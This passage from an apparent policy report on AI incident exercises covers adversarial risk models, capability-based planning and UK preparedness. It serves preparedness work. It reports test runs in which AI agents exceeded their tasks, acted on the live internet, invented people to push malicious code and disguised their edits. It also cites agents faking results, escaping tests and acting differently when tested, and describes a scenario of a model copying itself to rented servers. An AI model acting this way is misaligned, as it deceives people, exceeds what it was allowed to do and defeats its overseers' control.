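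Keeping the ranking secret doesn't solve the problem, because the attacker may find out things that the defender doesn't know. In another example from Brown and Cox, attack A has a 30% chance of success, attack B has a 60% chance, and a successful attack kills a million people. The defender can cut the deaths from a successful attack to 100,000 by concentrating on one type of attack, or to 200,000 by dividing the defence between both. If the attacker can learn very little in advance, he chooses B, and concentrating on B saves 540,000 lives on average, compared with 480,000 for dividing the defence. If he can discover in advance whether B would work, he switches to A in the 40% of cases where it wouldn't. Concentrating on B still saves 540,000 lives, but dividing the defence now saves 576,000. The best defence therefore depends on what the attacker can find out, which the formula doesn't include.

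Records of past attacks can mislead too. Brown and Cox invent the following history:

| Attackers | Successful A attacks | Successful B attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Elite | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| All | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

B works better than A for both elite and ordinary attackers, but A looks more successful overall only because elite attackers have nearly always chosen it. A defender who sees only the bottom row would strengthen her defences against A, which seems four times as likely to succeed. If those defences push everyone from A to B, each group's success rate roughly doubles. Planners could misread a log of AI incidents in the same way if, say, the most skilled criminals have so far preferred one method.

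Ezell, Bennett and colleagues (2010), in *Probabilistic risk analysis and terrorism risk*, defended the department's methods, but acknowledged that terrorists may adapt to defences and suggested game theory among several additional tools. In the exchange that followed, Ezell said that intelligence analysts already consider what terrorists know, and that nobody had proved that the methods in these toy examples would work at full scale. Brown and Cox answered that analysts can't consider knowledge they don't have, and that one counterexample is enough to refute a general claim. They are right about the logic, but a counterexample proves only that the formula can go wrong, not how often it does. Ezell's question about scale is fair for someone allocating a real budget.

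### Planning against the best-informed attacker

Brown, Carlyle and colleagues (2006), in *Defending Critical Infrastructure*, avoid forecasting the attack altogether. In their attacker-defender models, an attacker with limited resources knows everything about a system and chooses the attack that does the most damage. The operator then runs what is left of the system as well as possible. A fuller version begins with the choice of defences, which gives three nested decisions:

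minimise over defences [ maximise over attacks [ minimise over ways of running the damaged system (cost) ] ]

For every affordable set of defences, the planner works out the worst attack, taking into account how well the operator could cope with it. She then picks the set whose worst attack does the least damage. The 69/31 split solves a very simple problem of this kind.

Brown and colleagues applied the method to an imaginary electricity grid with 69 power lines, where attackers can strike four lines and the defender can protect eight. With no defences, the worst attack costs $915,023 an hour. The best defence protects only two of the four lines in that attack and reduces the cost to $421,028. A natural rule of thumb is to protect all four of those lines and then choose another four as well as possible. This stops the predicted attack completely, but the attackers strike elsewhere and the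 cost is $538,192 an hour, almost 28% more than with the best defence. An institution that rehearses one storyline and then repairs exactly what failed in the rehearsal is following much the same rule.

They also criticise ranked lists of assets to protect, because adding the next item on a list doesn't necessarily produce the best plan. A town with one bomb-disposal truck should keep it in the centre, but a town with two should probably keep them in two other places.

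The assumption that attackers know everything is too strong. Brown and colleagues consider it prudent because a less informed attacker can do no more damage than the model predicts. They are right about the damage, but the planner may overspend on protection against an opponent better informed than any real one. The method also needs a good model of the system. Electricity companies have one, which some solve thousands of times a day, but there is no comparable model of how a government, three cloud companies and a hospital would respond to an uncontrolled AI agent.

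### Attackers who are limited and ill-informed

Real attackers run out of money, misjudge their targets and repeat what worked last time. *Adversarial Risk Analysis (Overview)* (Banks, Gallego and colleagues, 2020) argues that game theory tends to produce pessimistic and expensive solutions because it assumes the most damaging attack possible, when opponents are often less ruthless or less calculating. Game theory also usually assumes that each side knows the other's aims and beliefs, which makes little sense when both sides are trying to hide them. In the two-target example, if the attacker picks A out of habit, the defender has a good reason to defend A.

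*Adversarial Risk Analysis* (Rios Insua, Rios and Banks, 2009) combines game theory with statistical risk analysis to deal with opponents like these. The defender expresses her uncertainty about the attacker's goals and beliefs as probabilities. She then simulates many possible attackers drawn from those probabilities and works out how each would respond to each defence. The share of attackers who choose each attack gives her its probability under that defence, and she picks the defence that does best on average.

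Ríos Insua, Banks and colleagues work through a small case in *Adversarial Risk Analysis as a Decomposition Method for Structured Expert Judgement Modelling*. For the attacker, a failed attack has a value of 0, a successful one has a value of 1, and not attacking has a value of *u*, somewhere in between. He attacks if he thinks his chance of success is greater than *u*. The defender doesn't know *u*, but she considers low values more likely and puts the average at one third. She believes he would estimate his chance of success at between 50% and 100% if she does nothing, and at between 10% and 40% if she defends. Simulating a million attackers gives a 92% probability of attack without the defence and 43% with it.

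The defence therefore deters attacks as well as protecting against them. Suppose the defender estimates that an attack has a 75% chance of success without the defence and a 25% chance with it. A planner who keeps the probability of attack fixed at 92% would calculate that the defence cuts the chance of a successful attack from 69% to 23%. With deterrence included, the chance falls to 11%. Ignoring the attacker's reaction can thus make a defence look worse than it is, as well as better. In this example, though, the attacker can only attack this target or do nothing. If there were a second target, some deterred attackers would attack it instead.

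One problem with the method is that the reasoning has no natural end. What the attacker does depends on what he expects the defender to do, which depends on what he thinks she expects of him, and so on. Rios and Rios Insua, in *Adversarial Risk Analysis for Counterterrorism Modeling*, follow this chain until the defender has no more information, assign a vague probability at that point, and check how much the answer depends on it. Banks and colleagues cite experiments in which people rarely reason more than two levels deep, except in highly structured games such as chess. It is unclear whether the same limit applies to AI agents.

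*Computational Efficiency in Multivariate Adversarial Risk Analysis Models* (2021) points out that adversarial risk analysis requires experts to describe the adversary's preferences and that the simulations take a lot of computation. The experts may also be wrong. Brown and Cox cite research by the psychologist Philip Tetlock to argue that experts' probabilities for what other nations and political leaders will do are slightly less useful than random guesses.

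Ríos Insua and colleagues report that their method's estimates vary far less than experts' direct guesses, unless the experts already have very precise information. Their comparison provides hardly any evidence that the method predicts real attackers. They represent direct guesses by numbers drawn at random between 0 and 1, with the sole condition that defending makes an attack less likely. For their own method, they fix the assumptions about the attacker and repeat a simulation of 10,000 draws many times. The variance is about 0.00002, which is what chance alone produces when 10,000 draws estimate a probability of two thirds, so the comparison mostly measures how large the simulation was.

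Exercise planners can still use the method's questions. Banks and colleagues distinguish uncertainty about chance outcomes, uncertainty about what the opponent wants, knows and has the resources to do, and uncertainty about how the opponent makes decisions. A planner can write a page on each without running a simulation.

### Human attackers, AI agents, and both together

When a person misuses AI, the person sets the goal, which may be money, revenge or a military advantage. The AI makes them faster or more skilled. Fear of arrest may deter them, and they may stop if someone pays them or if the attack becomes too expensive.

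An AI agent may also do damage while pursuing a goal that nobody intended. In *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier calls this "genie behavior", presumably because genies grant wishes in ways that people regret. Prison sentences can't deter the agent, though they may make the company that runs it more careful. But that company usually wants the agent to stop and can give responders its logs. The agent counts as an adaptive hazard if it tries something else when one route fails, even if it isn't hostile.

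An incident can involve both a human adversary and an AI system that acts against his wishes. Suppose a criminal sends an agent to copy a clinic's files, and the agent also disables the clinic's backups. The criminal didn't want this, because it will bring in the police. Paying him won't restore the backups, and arresting him may not stop the agent. A team that has rehearsed only for criminals may spend the first day negotiating with someone who no longer controls the agent, while a team that has rehearsed only for runaway agents may shut this one down and forget that the criminal can start another.

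### The UK AI Security Institute's 122 test runs

In July 2026, during tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), AI agents took action against real people and organisations. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), published in August, the institute ran cybersecurity challenges on simulated networks 122 times with seven AI models. In 10 of those runs, agents went beyond the task and took a total of 19 actions on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

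In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to persuade the project's maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. When someone publicly questioned the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity. Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone, and its aim throughout was to solve the challenge.

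This is good evidence that an AI agent can react to a defence as a human attacker does, but poor evidence of how often that happens. Ten runs out of 122 is 8%, but AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse. In some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to conclude that it couldn't solve the task within the rules, although it also misbehaved in some runs where it had the instructions it needed. The runs weren't independent, since one agent left public messages and accounts that later agents found and used. Most of the 19 actions were part of one sustained effort.

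AISI also doesn't know how far the agents believed they were in a fictional test. Models may behave differently when they recognise a test, so their behaviour in tests may not predict what they would do elsewhere.

The behaviour began on 25 July, but AISI did not notice it until 28 July, when general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test system. Staff stopped all the runs and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert. AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the evaluation as it ran, and is now adding some. It found no resulting harm in the outside world, but says that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, and that avoiding it depended on human vigilance.

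Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* presents the runs as part of a growing problem of control. They are not unique. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, has documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, broke out of tests or faked results. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examines OpenAI agents that coordinated an attack on the AI company Hugging Face. It is hard to tell from the 44 incidents whether the problem is growing relative to the use of agents, because nobody knows how many runs went well.

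### What an exercise needs when the hazard reacts

A fixed script can't adapt the hazard's behavior to the players' decisions. Planners can write alternative branches, but three options at each of five decisions already make 3⁵ = 243 possible paths. A live opposing team is more practical. Its members play the attacker or the AI agent and choose their moves after seeing what the defenders do, so they only have to invent the path that the exercise takes.

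Planners have to decide what the opposing team wants, what resources it has and how much it can see. A team that hears everything the defenders say resembles the all-knowing attacker in the models of Brown and colleagues, which is useful for finding the worst case but unrealistic for most criminals. A team that plays an AI agent should be motivated by a task rather than by hostility, and it should be able to act in several places at once and continue while the defenders deliberate. Planners could run the exercise once with a well-informed opponent and once with an opponent who repeats old methods. If the defenders do well only in the second run, their plan depends on the attacker being poorly informed.

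Brown and colleagues, with their students, produced about 70 case studies in which teams used public information to look for the most damaging attacks on real infrastructure. They found that the worst attacks and the best defences can be counterintuitive. The case studies were mathematical analyses without defenders responding in real time, so they are better evidence for using an opposing team to design a scenario than for having one play it.

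Even with an opposing team, planners need a branching storyline for what neither side controls, such as journalists, regulators and power cuts. They can write it as rules instead of a timetable. For instance, the agent reaches the second hospital unless the players cut off its access within the first hour, and the regulator calls 30 minutes after the first public report.

Some defences should fail midway through an exercise. At AISI, a maintainer refused the malicious code. An exercise could start from the same facts but have a tired maintainer accept it, so that the players have to find out who has installed it and whom to warn. Another could let the players revoke an agent's password and then show activity from a second account they had missed. The facilitator shouldn't announce the failure. Players should get only the evidence they would have in real life, such as an odd log entry, so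 that the exercise tests whether they notice. The failure also has to come from a plausible weakness, or players will reasonably complain that the organisers cheated.

The players should also have to decide what to publish. AISI told the software platform GitHub about the agents' activity, worked with it to remove what the agents had left behind and notify affected users, and contacted other affected parties. It then published a general account and a technical report. In a live incident, an early warning helps potential victims protect themselves, but a human attacker or an agent with internet access may read it and change methods. Planners can include this trade-off by requiring the players to issue a public statement at a set time and showing it to the opposing team.

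A live opponent makes exercises harder to compare. Groups in Robot Insurgency faced nearly the same event, but with a live opponent events can differ more, so one group may do better because it is more capable or because its opponents made a mistake. Planners can reduce this problem by keeping the opening, the opponent's goal and the members of the opposing team the same, and by recording how long each group takes to detect and contain the threat. Even then, the defenders may learn only that team's habits. The argument for these features is based on how adaptive hazards behave and doesn't establish whether the features improve responses to real incidents.

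### Do published scenarios help attackers?

Publishing the ShakeOut scenario didn't make the San Andreas Fault more dangerous, but publishing an AI scenario might help an attacker, though only if it contains something useful that he couldn't easily learn elsewhere. Brown and colleagues found that public sources often provide all the information needed to plan a devastating attack on an infrastructure system. If so, there is little point in keeping a general storyline secret. But a report that identifies the most damaging combination of targets would help an attacker, because the grid example suggests that the worst attack isn't obvious.

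Secrecy about defences is more valuable when the hazard is an adversary or an adaptive AI system. Brown and colleagues describe a model of border patrols near Yuma, Arizona. In it, the chance of detecting infiltrators is 11% if they can see two checkpoints, an observation post, patrols, sensors and a helicopter. With one hidden group of sensors and two surprise roadblocks, it is 60%. Brown and colleagues expect infiltrators to learn about the hidden defences eventually.

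In the two-target example, suppose the planner has one guard team that can't be split, and she posts it at A on a random 69% of days and at B on the others. If the attacker knows these percentages but not where the team is today, the expected loss is 22.5 at either target, the same as with the divided budget. If he also knows where the team is, he attacks the other target, and the average loss rises to 0.6875 × 30 + 0.3125 × 50 ≈ 36. She can therefore publish the percentages as long as she keeps the daily roster secret.

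Brown and Cox argue that publishing credible information about research and countermeasures may discourage attacks by persuading attackers that an option isn't worth trying. In their example with attacks A and B, an attacker who can find out in advance whether each would work has a 28% chance of learning that both would fail, in which case he does nothing.

The case for publishing a scenario also depends on whether defenders act on it. Suppose there are 100 attempted attacks a year and half succeed. A published scenario leads organisations to prepare, which cuts the success rate to 40%, but it also prompts more attempts. If attempts rise to 110, 44 attacks succeed instead of 50, and publication does net harm only if attempts rise above 125. But if organisations change nothing, the success rate stays at 50% and any increase in attempts means more successful attacks.

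There doesn't seem to be a documented case of an attacker using a published exercise scenario, but an attacker would be unlikely to disclose it. AI agents may make this more likely because they can search public material quickly. In the AISI runs, one agent researched a project's maintainers before contacting them. It seems reasonable to publish the event, its consequences and the decisions that players found difficult, and to withhold unfixed weaknesses. By this standard, RAND was right to publish Robot Insurgency. A hostile government probably already knows that the United States can't easily shut down machines in other countries, but a list of the companies that would refuse to help might be useful to it.

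## Choosing what to rehearse: a few named scenarios or many varied ones

An institution that has time to rehearse two or three AI incidents a year must choose which ones. It can work out a few named scenarios in detail, or describe dozens of varied events in a paragraph each and identify what it would need to be able to do in all of them. The choice depends largely on transfer, meaning how much preparing for one event helps with a different one. If transfer is high, almost any well-made scenario will do, but if it is low, a finance ministry could rehearse Robot Insurgency every year and still be unprepared for an AI agent that quietly empties people's bank accounts.

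### The case for a few detailed scenarios

Suppose an AI model that its developer hasn't released copies itself to computers rented from a cloud company. Someone has to notice, an agency has to take charge, and that agency needs the legal power to make the cloud company switch the machines off. Officials can write "the government will coordinate the response" without knowing who would do these things or whether they have that power, but they need the answers from the start of a concrete scenario. The example comes from *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026), which argues for using many scenarios but also holds that imagining this one event is enough to work out who would detect it, which agency would be responsible and what powers that agency would need.

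Detailed scenarios also reveal conflicts between institutions' plans. A ministry may count on the regulator to order a shutdown while the regulator counts on the ministry, and both may rely on the same six forensic specialists. Each plan looks sensible on its own, and the conflict appears only when a scenario requires both to be carried out at the same time.

The AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* makes a similar case for policies. The group, which published the forecast AI 2027, thinks many AI policies turn out to be flawed when somebody tries to write a plausible story in which they make the world better. It found such a flaw in its own work while drafting a scenario in which the United States and China agree to pause AI development before AI systems become superhuman programmers. The writers realised that such an agreement would be much harder without ways to verify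 it, and that much of the necessary technology didn't exist. They added a crash programme earlier in the story to develop that technology, and changed their own policy priorities.

Scenario writers ask at each step what happens next and whether everyone in the story is acting on their incentives. Both questions are useful for incident plans. A cloud company that would lose money by disconnecting its customers may call its lawyers before it complies, so a plan that assumes instant cooperation is probably too optimistic.

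The AI Futures Project treats this test as a minimum, since a policy that works in one plausible scenario may still be a bad policy. The evidence for the test is also thin, because it consists of one example of a policy that improved, reported by the people who recommend the test.

A small set of scenarios also gives agencies a shared basis for exercises. According to the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, the 15 National Planning Scenarios that the US government drew up in the 2000s became the foundation of its National Exercise Program, so any level of government could use them. Detailed scenarios take a lot of work, and nobody is likely to put as much into each of 30 AI incidents as went into the ShakeOut earthquake scenario.

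### The case against

A detailed story is nearly always improbable as a whole, because every added detail is one more thing that could turn out differently. Detail also makes the story easier to imagine, which tends to make people think it more likely. The AI Futures Project acknowledges this effect and considers anchoring too much on one scenario perhaps the biggest risk of its method. This is partly why it writes several scenarios with different starting conditions.

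Rehearsing a scenario can be useful even if the scenario is unlikely. An office that practises for a fire in the third-floor kitchen is better prepared for one in the basement, even if the kitchen never burns. The greater risk is that preparations fit the scenario too closely, as when Britain planned for influenza and then faced a coronavirus that people without symptoms could spread. Similarly, a team might become very good at disconnecting an agent from one company's servers, but that skill would help much less with a model that thousands of people have already downloaded.

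The choice of scenarios can also reflect what worries the people who write them. GAO, which audits the US government for Congress, reported in 2005 that 12 of the 15 National Planning Scenarios were terrorist attacks. The other three were an earthquake, a hurricane and an influenza pandemic. The list did not include floods, the country's most frequent natural disaster.

Terrorism scenarios dominate by design. The Department of Homeland Security's (DHS) *Target Capabilities List* (2007), which describes what the country should be able to do in a major emergency, explains that the United States had less experience with terrorist attacks than with natural disasters. DHS officials also told the Government Accountability Office (GAO) that the scenarios were not a ranking of risks. This is a sensible way to choose exercises, since people probably learn more from practising what they have never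 done. But it is a poor guide to how a county that floods every spring should spend its money, and state and local officials complained to GAO that federal grants focused too heavily on terrorism.

### How much of the US preparation could transfer

DHS didn't expect its 15 events to happen as written. It listed the tasks that each would require, removed duplicates, and had more than 1,600 tasks by 2005. From these it picked about 300 critical ones and defined 36 capabilities needed to perform them, such as getting preventive medicine to a whole population in time. (The 2007 version has 37 capabilities and nearly 4,800 tasks.)

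Mengesha and colleagues write that the choice of scenarios skewed the list of capabilities towards terrorism. GAO's figures suggest that the skew was much smaller than one might expect, since terrorist attacks made up 80% of the scenarios but only 6 of the 36 capabilities (17%) were specific to terrorism. DHS officials estimated that responders would have to perform about 80% of the tasks in any scenario. One expert told GAO that managing the Pentagon site on 11 September 2001 had combined five familiar routines: a plane crash, a building fire, a collapsed structure, a crime scene and crowd control.

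This is encouraging, but GAO compared written descriptions of capabilities and did not test whether a team trained on one event did better in another. Some descriptions, such as "communications", are broad enough to apply to any event. The 20% of tasks that don't carry over may also decide the outcome. Responding to a flood gives a city practice in running a command centre and answering the press, which it would also need to do if an AI agent disabled its water supply, but no practice in revoking the agent's passwords.

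A scenario may also cover the right kind of event but understate how severe it could be. The 15 planning scenarios included a major hurricane, but the White House's review of Hurricane Katrina found that they "do not fully anticipate some of the worst disaster scenarios", as quoted in the trade journal Domestic Preparedness.

Fixed sets of scenarios also become outdated. Mengesha and colleagues complain that scenarios from the mid-2000s kept shaping the US list of target capabilities long after the threats had changed. When a new set of "core capabilities" replaced the list, the *Crosswalk of Target Capabilities to Core Capabilities* matched all 37 old capabilities to new ones, so the old scenarios may have kept some influence.

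### Capability-based planning for AI

Capability-based planning means deciding what an institution must be able to do across many possible events, rather than preparing for the most likely one. FEMA (2020) explains that planning separately for every threat would take enormous time and resources.

AI incidents also involve deep uncertainty, in which experts cannot agree on the probabilities or on the model for estimating them. Suppose an escaped AI agent would cause £50 billion of damage. One expert thinks the chance is 1 in 20 a year, and another thinks it is 1 in 20,000. The expected loss is then either £2.5 billion or £2.5 million a year, so the risk could rank near the top or the bottom of a national list. But both experts can agree that the government would have to find the agent and cut off its computers.

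Mengesha and colleagues begin with four classes of threat and choose three two-way questions for each:

| Threat class | What varies between scenarios |
|---|---|
| Loss of control | Is the AI capability in few hands or many? Is the harm tangible? Has AI begun to improve itself recursively? |
| Power concentration | Does someone intend the outcome? Does the actor have authority to use AI this way? Does the AI act without human approval? |
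| AI and biology | Does someone intend the outcome? Does the actor have authority? Is the capability in few hands or many? |
| AI and cyber | Does someone intend the outcome? Is the capability in few hands or many? Does the AI act without human approval? |

Three questions with two answers each give eight combinations, and the researchers look for a scenario to fit each one. Four classes should therefore yield 32 scenarios, but the paper mentions 28 in one place and 29 in another.

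The grid makes planners consider combinations they might otherwise miss. People inventing a cyber incident usually think of hackers, but half the combinations require an unintended incident. An example would be an agent straying beyond its task, as some did in the UK AI Security Institute's tests.

Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that the grid doesn't eliminate bias. They chose the classes and the questions, and they preferred scenarios with a clear trigger or tangible harm, which makes slow damage easier to miss. When several scenarios fit the same combination, they took the more severe one, so the library probably leans towards catastrophic scenarios.

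They next list 65 government capabilities, each consisting of a function, such as "immediate containment and cut-off", and a target, such as "compute" (the computers that run AI). Separating the two helps because a government may be able to make a company withdraw a chatbot but have no way to recall copies of a model that people have downloaded.

Raters then judge each capability in each scenario. They answer three yes-or-no questions, which the paper calls gates:

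- Applicable: does the scenario create a need for this capability?
- Deployable: could a competent government use it in time without having prepared?
- Necessary: would the response fail without it, because nothing else could realistically replace it?

They also score effectiveness from 1 (negligible) to 3 (changes the course of the crisis). Externalities, or side effects, are scored from 1 (ordinary downsides) to 3 (severe harm, such as damage that lasts for years or falls on people who faced little of the original risk).

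### Rating one capability in one scenario

The example below pairs the capability "containment and cut-off of compute" with the scenario in which a model copies itself to rented computers. Its times and ratings are invented, but they follow the rules that Mengesha and colleagues set out.

- Hour 0: The model copies itself to one cloud company's machines. Nobody knows.
- Hour 6: The developer notices and tells the government.
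- Hour 24: All the copies are still at that company.
- Day 3: Copies are running at four companies in three countries.

The rater looks for the earliest point at which action is needed, a well-meaning government would know this and agree to act, and the action would reach its target. At hour 0 the government knows nothing, so she chooses hour 6. She assumes that earlier links in the response are missing and later ones are in place, so the warning in this example comes from the developer rather than a government monitoring team.

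The capability is applicable. She gives it 3 for effectiveness, because switching off one company's machines would stop the spread. She also rates it necessary, since the developer can secure its own computers but can't switch off somebody else's. She gives side effects a 2, because other customers would lose service for a few hours.

To decide whether the capability is deployable, she moves forward to hour 24, the last point before delay makes the action less effective or more harmful. She asks whether an unprepared government could find the right law and the right engineers within a day. She thinks it could not, so she judges that the capability is not deployable and that the government would have to build it in advance.

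Suppose the researchers have given the scenario the highest severity, 3, because nobody could regain control once the copies had spread. The rating then has these results under the paper's five decision rules:

| Decision rule | Condition | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| No-regret | Applicable, effectiveness at least 2, side effects at most 2 | Yes |
| Decisive only | Effectiveness 3, side effects at most 2 | Yes |
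| Do no harm | Effectiveness at least 2, side effects 1 | No |
| Load-bearing | Necessary, effectiveness at least 2 | Yes |
| Worst case | Necessary, effectiveness at least 2, severity 3 | Yes |

The planner repeats this for every scenario and, for each rule, calculates the share of scenarios in which the capability meets it. If the capability meets the no-regret rule in 14 of 28 scenarios, its score for that rule is 0.50. A government that changes its priorities can switch to another rule without collecting new ratings.

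The results can depend on a single judgement. If the shutdown also cut off a hospital, the rater might give side effects a 3, and the capability would no longer meet the no-regret or decisive-only rule.

### What the pilot found

Mengesha and colleagues rated only 13 of the 65 capabilities against the 28 scenarios, or 364 of 1,820 combinations. They rated each capability at most twice, and did so themselves instead of asking a panel of outside experts. They call the results illustrative and treat the specific ranking as tentative. The main obstacle to rating the rest is the expert time required. They also tried having language models assign ratings, which might save time, but they say someone would first have to check those ratings against expert judgement.

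Mengesha and colleagues found that some loss-of-control scenarios required up to 12 of the 13 capabilities at once. If a government had a 90% chance of having each of those 12 ready, independently of the others, it would have all of them only 28% of the time (0.9¹² ≈ 0.28). They conclude that a government with only some of the capabilities may effectively have nothing. This seems too strong, because their definition of "necessary" includes capabilities that other necessary measures depend on, so every step in a long chain of actions counts as necessary. A yes-or-no answer also can't record that a response missing one step was slow and messy but still saved many lives. The result is a better argument for rehearsing the whole chain than for dismissing partial preparations.

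Two forms of coordination, "institutional mobilisation" and "international joint action", ranked high under nearly every rule. Mengesha and colleagues suggest that a government could therefore start on both before settling its attitude to risk. But four of the five rules require an effectiveness of only 2, so it isn't surprising that they largely agree. Counting scenarios also favours capabilities that help a little in almost all of them. Under the decisive-only rule, which requires a 3, institutional mobilisation fell to 0.04, or about 1 scenario in 28, while containment of deployed AI systems rose to 0.32, or about 9 in 28.

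The paper's advice on coordination is still good. It is to choose a lead institution for each type of crisis in advance and to check which contacts the government already has with AI companies and allied regulators. Both measures are cheap and would be worthwhile even if the rankings turned out to be wrong.

The pilot also suggests that governments could improvise more in biological and cyber emergencies than in loss-of-control or power-concentration ones. The gap between the capabilities a scenario required and those a government could use without preparation was 38% for biology and 36% for cyber, compared with 62% for loss of control and 57% for power concentration. Scenarios within a class differed from each other about as much as the classes did. If this holds up with more raters, a government would learn rather little from practising one loss-of-control incident about how it would handle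 the next.

### Both sides need scenarios

Every rating in the matrix is a judgement about a capability in a particular scenario. DHS likewise needed its 15 events to produce a list of capabilities. The dispute is therefore about how many scenarios to use, how to sample them and what to conclude from them.

Rehearsing a detailed scenario can reveal problems that a one-paragraph description can't, such as a shutdown order that would take nine hours because two departments each think the other must sign it. A library of short scenarios is useful for finding how many scenarios require a shutdown order, for example 20 of 28.

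Counting the scenarios in which a capability helps implicitly treats all scenarios as equally likely. Suppose a library has eight loss-of-control scenarios and eight cyber scenarios. Capability X helps in six loss-of-control scenarios and one cyber scenario, while capability Y helps in one and five, so X ranks higher by seven to six. But if each cyber scenario is four times as likely as each loss-of-control scenario, X scores 6 + 4 × 1 = 10 and Y scores 1 + 4 × 5 = 21. Mengesha and colleagues accept that, without explicit weights, the mix of scenarios in the library determines the weighting. Their method is useful for finding missing capabilities but much less useful for dividing a budget between them.

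Identifying a gap does not close it either. A later GAO report found that US states and other jurisdictions had consistently rated some capabilities, including disaster housing and cybersecurity, in the lowest category since 2013. FEMA had encouraged them to address the known gaps but had not determined what steps were needed.

### Three British approaches

The UK government uses a risk ranking, a capabilities assessment and a set of named AI futures, which makes it a useful comparison. The National Risk Register ranks threats by likelihood and impact. It is based on the classified National Security Risk Assessment, which the UK Government describes as its single authoritative account of the most serious acute risks. According to Mengesha and colleagues, the assessment leaves out emerging risks that are more than two years away or expected less than once in 100,000 years. Their sources for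 these limits date from 2018 and 2021, and the government has since reformed the assessment extensively, so the limits may have changed.

They also object that the register treats AI as a chronic (long-running) risk rather than a possible sudden emergency. MLex's *AI, cybersecurity at center of UK resilience plan* (2026) reports that the government's July 2026 resilience paper attributes faster and larger cyberattacks to frontier AI. That concern is reasonable, but it doesn't cover an agent that escapes with no attacker involved.

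The National Capabilities Assessment examines what the government can do in an emergency. Mengesha and colleagues report that the 2026 assessment covered all 23 UK response capabilities and, for the first time, had a red team challenge the results. They think the assessment is the right place for AI preparedness but lacks a set of AI scenarios. They also found no body responsible for working out which AI capabilities the departments need between them.

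The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) describes five named futures: Slow Burn, Open Frontier, Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off. The office hopes that all departments will use them as a shared baseline. To create the original set in 2023, it combined the two extremes of each of five uncertainties, which gave 32 possible futures. It removed the implausible or incoherent ones, and experts voted for the five of the remaining 13 that they considered most diverse and informative. The office used broadly the same method for the new set, but with six uncertainties.

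| | Starting point | Result | Gap for AI incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Risk Register | Individual risks | A ranking by likelihood and impact | Needs probabilities that experts dispute |
| National Capabilities Assessment | 23 response capabilities | A judgement of what government can do | Has no set of AI scenarios |
| *AI Scenarios 2030* | Six uncertainties | Five named futures | Describes worlds, not emergencies |

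The Government Office for Science gives no likelihoods for its scenarios and leaves out UK policy interventions, so that departments can test their own policies in each one. In the Take-Off scenario, AI systems with concealed goals have significant control over critical systems, but an exercise planner would still have to decide which system fails, when, and who gets called.

Mengesha and colleagues compared their library with the five futures and found that every scenario could occur in at least two of them. They conclude that preparing for these scenarios is a "no-regret" choice by the government's own standards. That goes too far, because most of the scenarios don't fit Slow Burn, and the government may well regret some of the spending if AI progress does slow down.

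### Combining a library with named cases

An institution could plan with a broad library of scenarios, rehearse a few named ones and test itself on ones it has not seen. Nobody seems to have tested this combination, but each part makes up for a weakness in the others.

The library can consist of short scenarios sampled on a grid, as in the pilot. Its purpose is to show which capabilities recur and which are decisive, and the institution should revise it whenever certain agreed events occur, such as a new kind of AI incident. Planners can then choose named cases that between them require as many of the important capabilities as possible. For example:

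- Agents that nobody controls are running on machines in several countries, and the players have to find out who can shut them down.
- A hospital depends on the AI system that is misbehaving, so switching it off would harm patients.
- Nothing has broken yet, but a developer reports that it can't account for a copy of its model.

Three versions of Robot Insurgency would be more dramatic but cover less. It is also worth rerunning the same named case after the institution has fixed the problems it found, to check that the fixes work.

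Improvement on a familiar case may only show that people have learned that scenario. Suppose a team takes five hours to contain an AI agent in its first exercise and two hours when it repeats the exercise after training. On an unseen case of similar difficulty, comparable untrained teams take five hours and the trained team takes four and a half. Training saved three hours on the familiar case but only half an hour on the new one, so about a sixth of the improvement transferred. An organiser who measured only the familiar case would greatly overestimate how much the training helps with new ones. The comparison with untrained teams is essential because a difference in times could otherwise come from one case being easier than the other.

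Someone outside the training team should choose the unseen cases. The UK may already have suitable people. In April 2026 the minister Dan Jarvis told Parliament that the Cabinet Office had developed a programme in which independent experts examine preparedness for the most significant risks in the National Security Risk Assessment (Parallel Parliament, *UK Resilience Academy*, 2026). The programme's stated task is to scrutinise plans, but the same experts could pick a scenario the night before an exercise.

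Unseen cases from the institution's own library will miss whatever its writers overlooked, so some should come from elsewhere. Real incidents that happened after the library was complete are a good source, because nobody could have chosen them to suit the plan. An unseen case can test each team only once. An institution with time for three exercises a year might use two for named cases and one for an unseen case, which would use up a library of 28 slowly enough for its writers to keep it current.

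## How exercises on AI incidents are run and what they have found

Most published exercises on AI incidents are discussions that last a few hours. Players hear about an invented crisis and decide what they would do, then learn that it has got worse and decide again. RAND Europe, the UK AI Security Institute and the Quebec AI research institute Mila used this format in Germany, the Netherlands and France, where senior officials discussed how they would respond to the misuse of a fictional AI model called FlowGPT.

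### The FlowGPT exercises

Shamir and colleagues describe sessions that each put 15 to 20 officials in the roles of cabinet members. In the scenario, their government has publicly backed and funded the company that built FlowGPT, and criminals are using the model for large-scale cyberattacks.

In the exercise, the cabinet first had to decide whether the incident was a national crisis or a routine problem for the police and the cybersecurity agency. The players had no agreed way to tell, so they spent time debating this instead of responding.

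The cabinet would also find it hard to act against the company, because doing so would mean admitting a failure of governance and harming a strategic asset that public money had helped to build. It can't easily judge whether action is necessary, because its only assessments of the model are those the company chooses to provide, and the company has a reason to play down the danger when its main product is at stake.

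In the second turn, a rival model appears that is as capable as FlowGPT and has few safety restrictions. It is open-weight, meaning anybody can download it and run it on their own computer. A government can press FlowGPT's developer to block criminals' accounts, but nobody can block a copy on a criminal's own machine. The rival also makes action against FlowGPT less useful. If three quarters of the criminals would switch to the rival, blocking them from FlowGPT stops only a quarter of the attacks.

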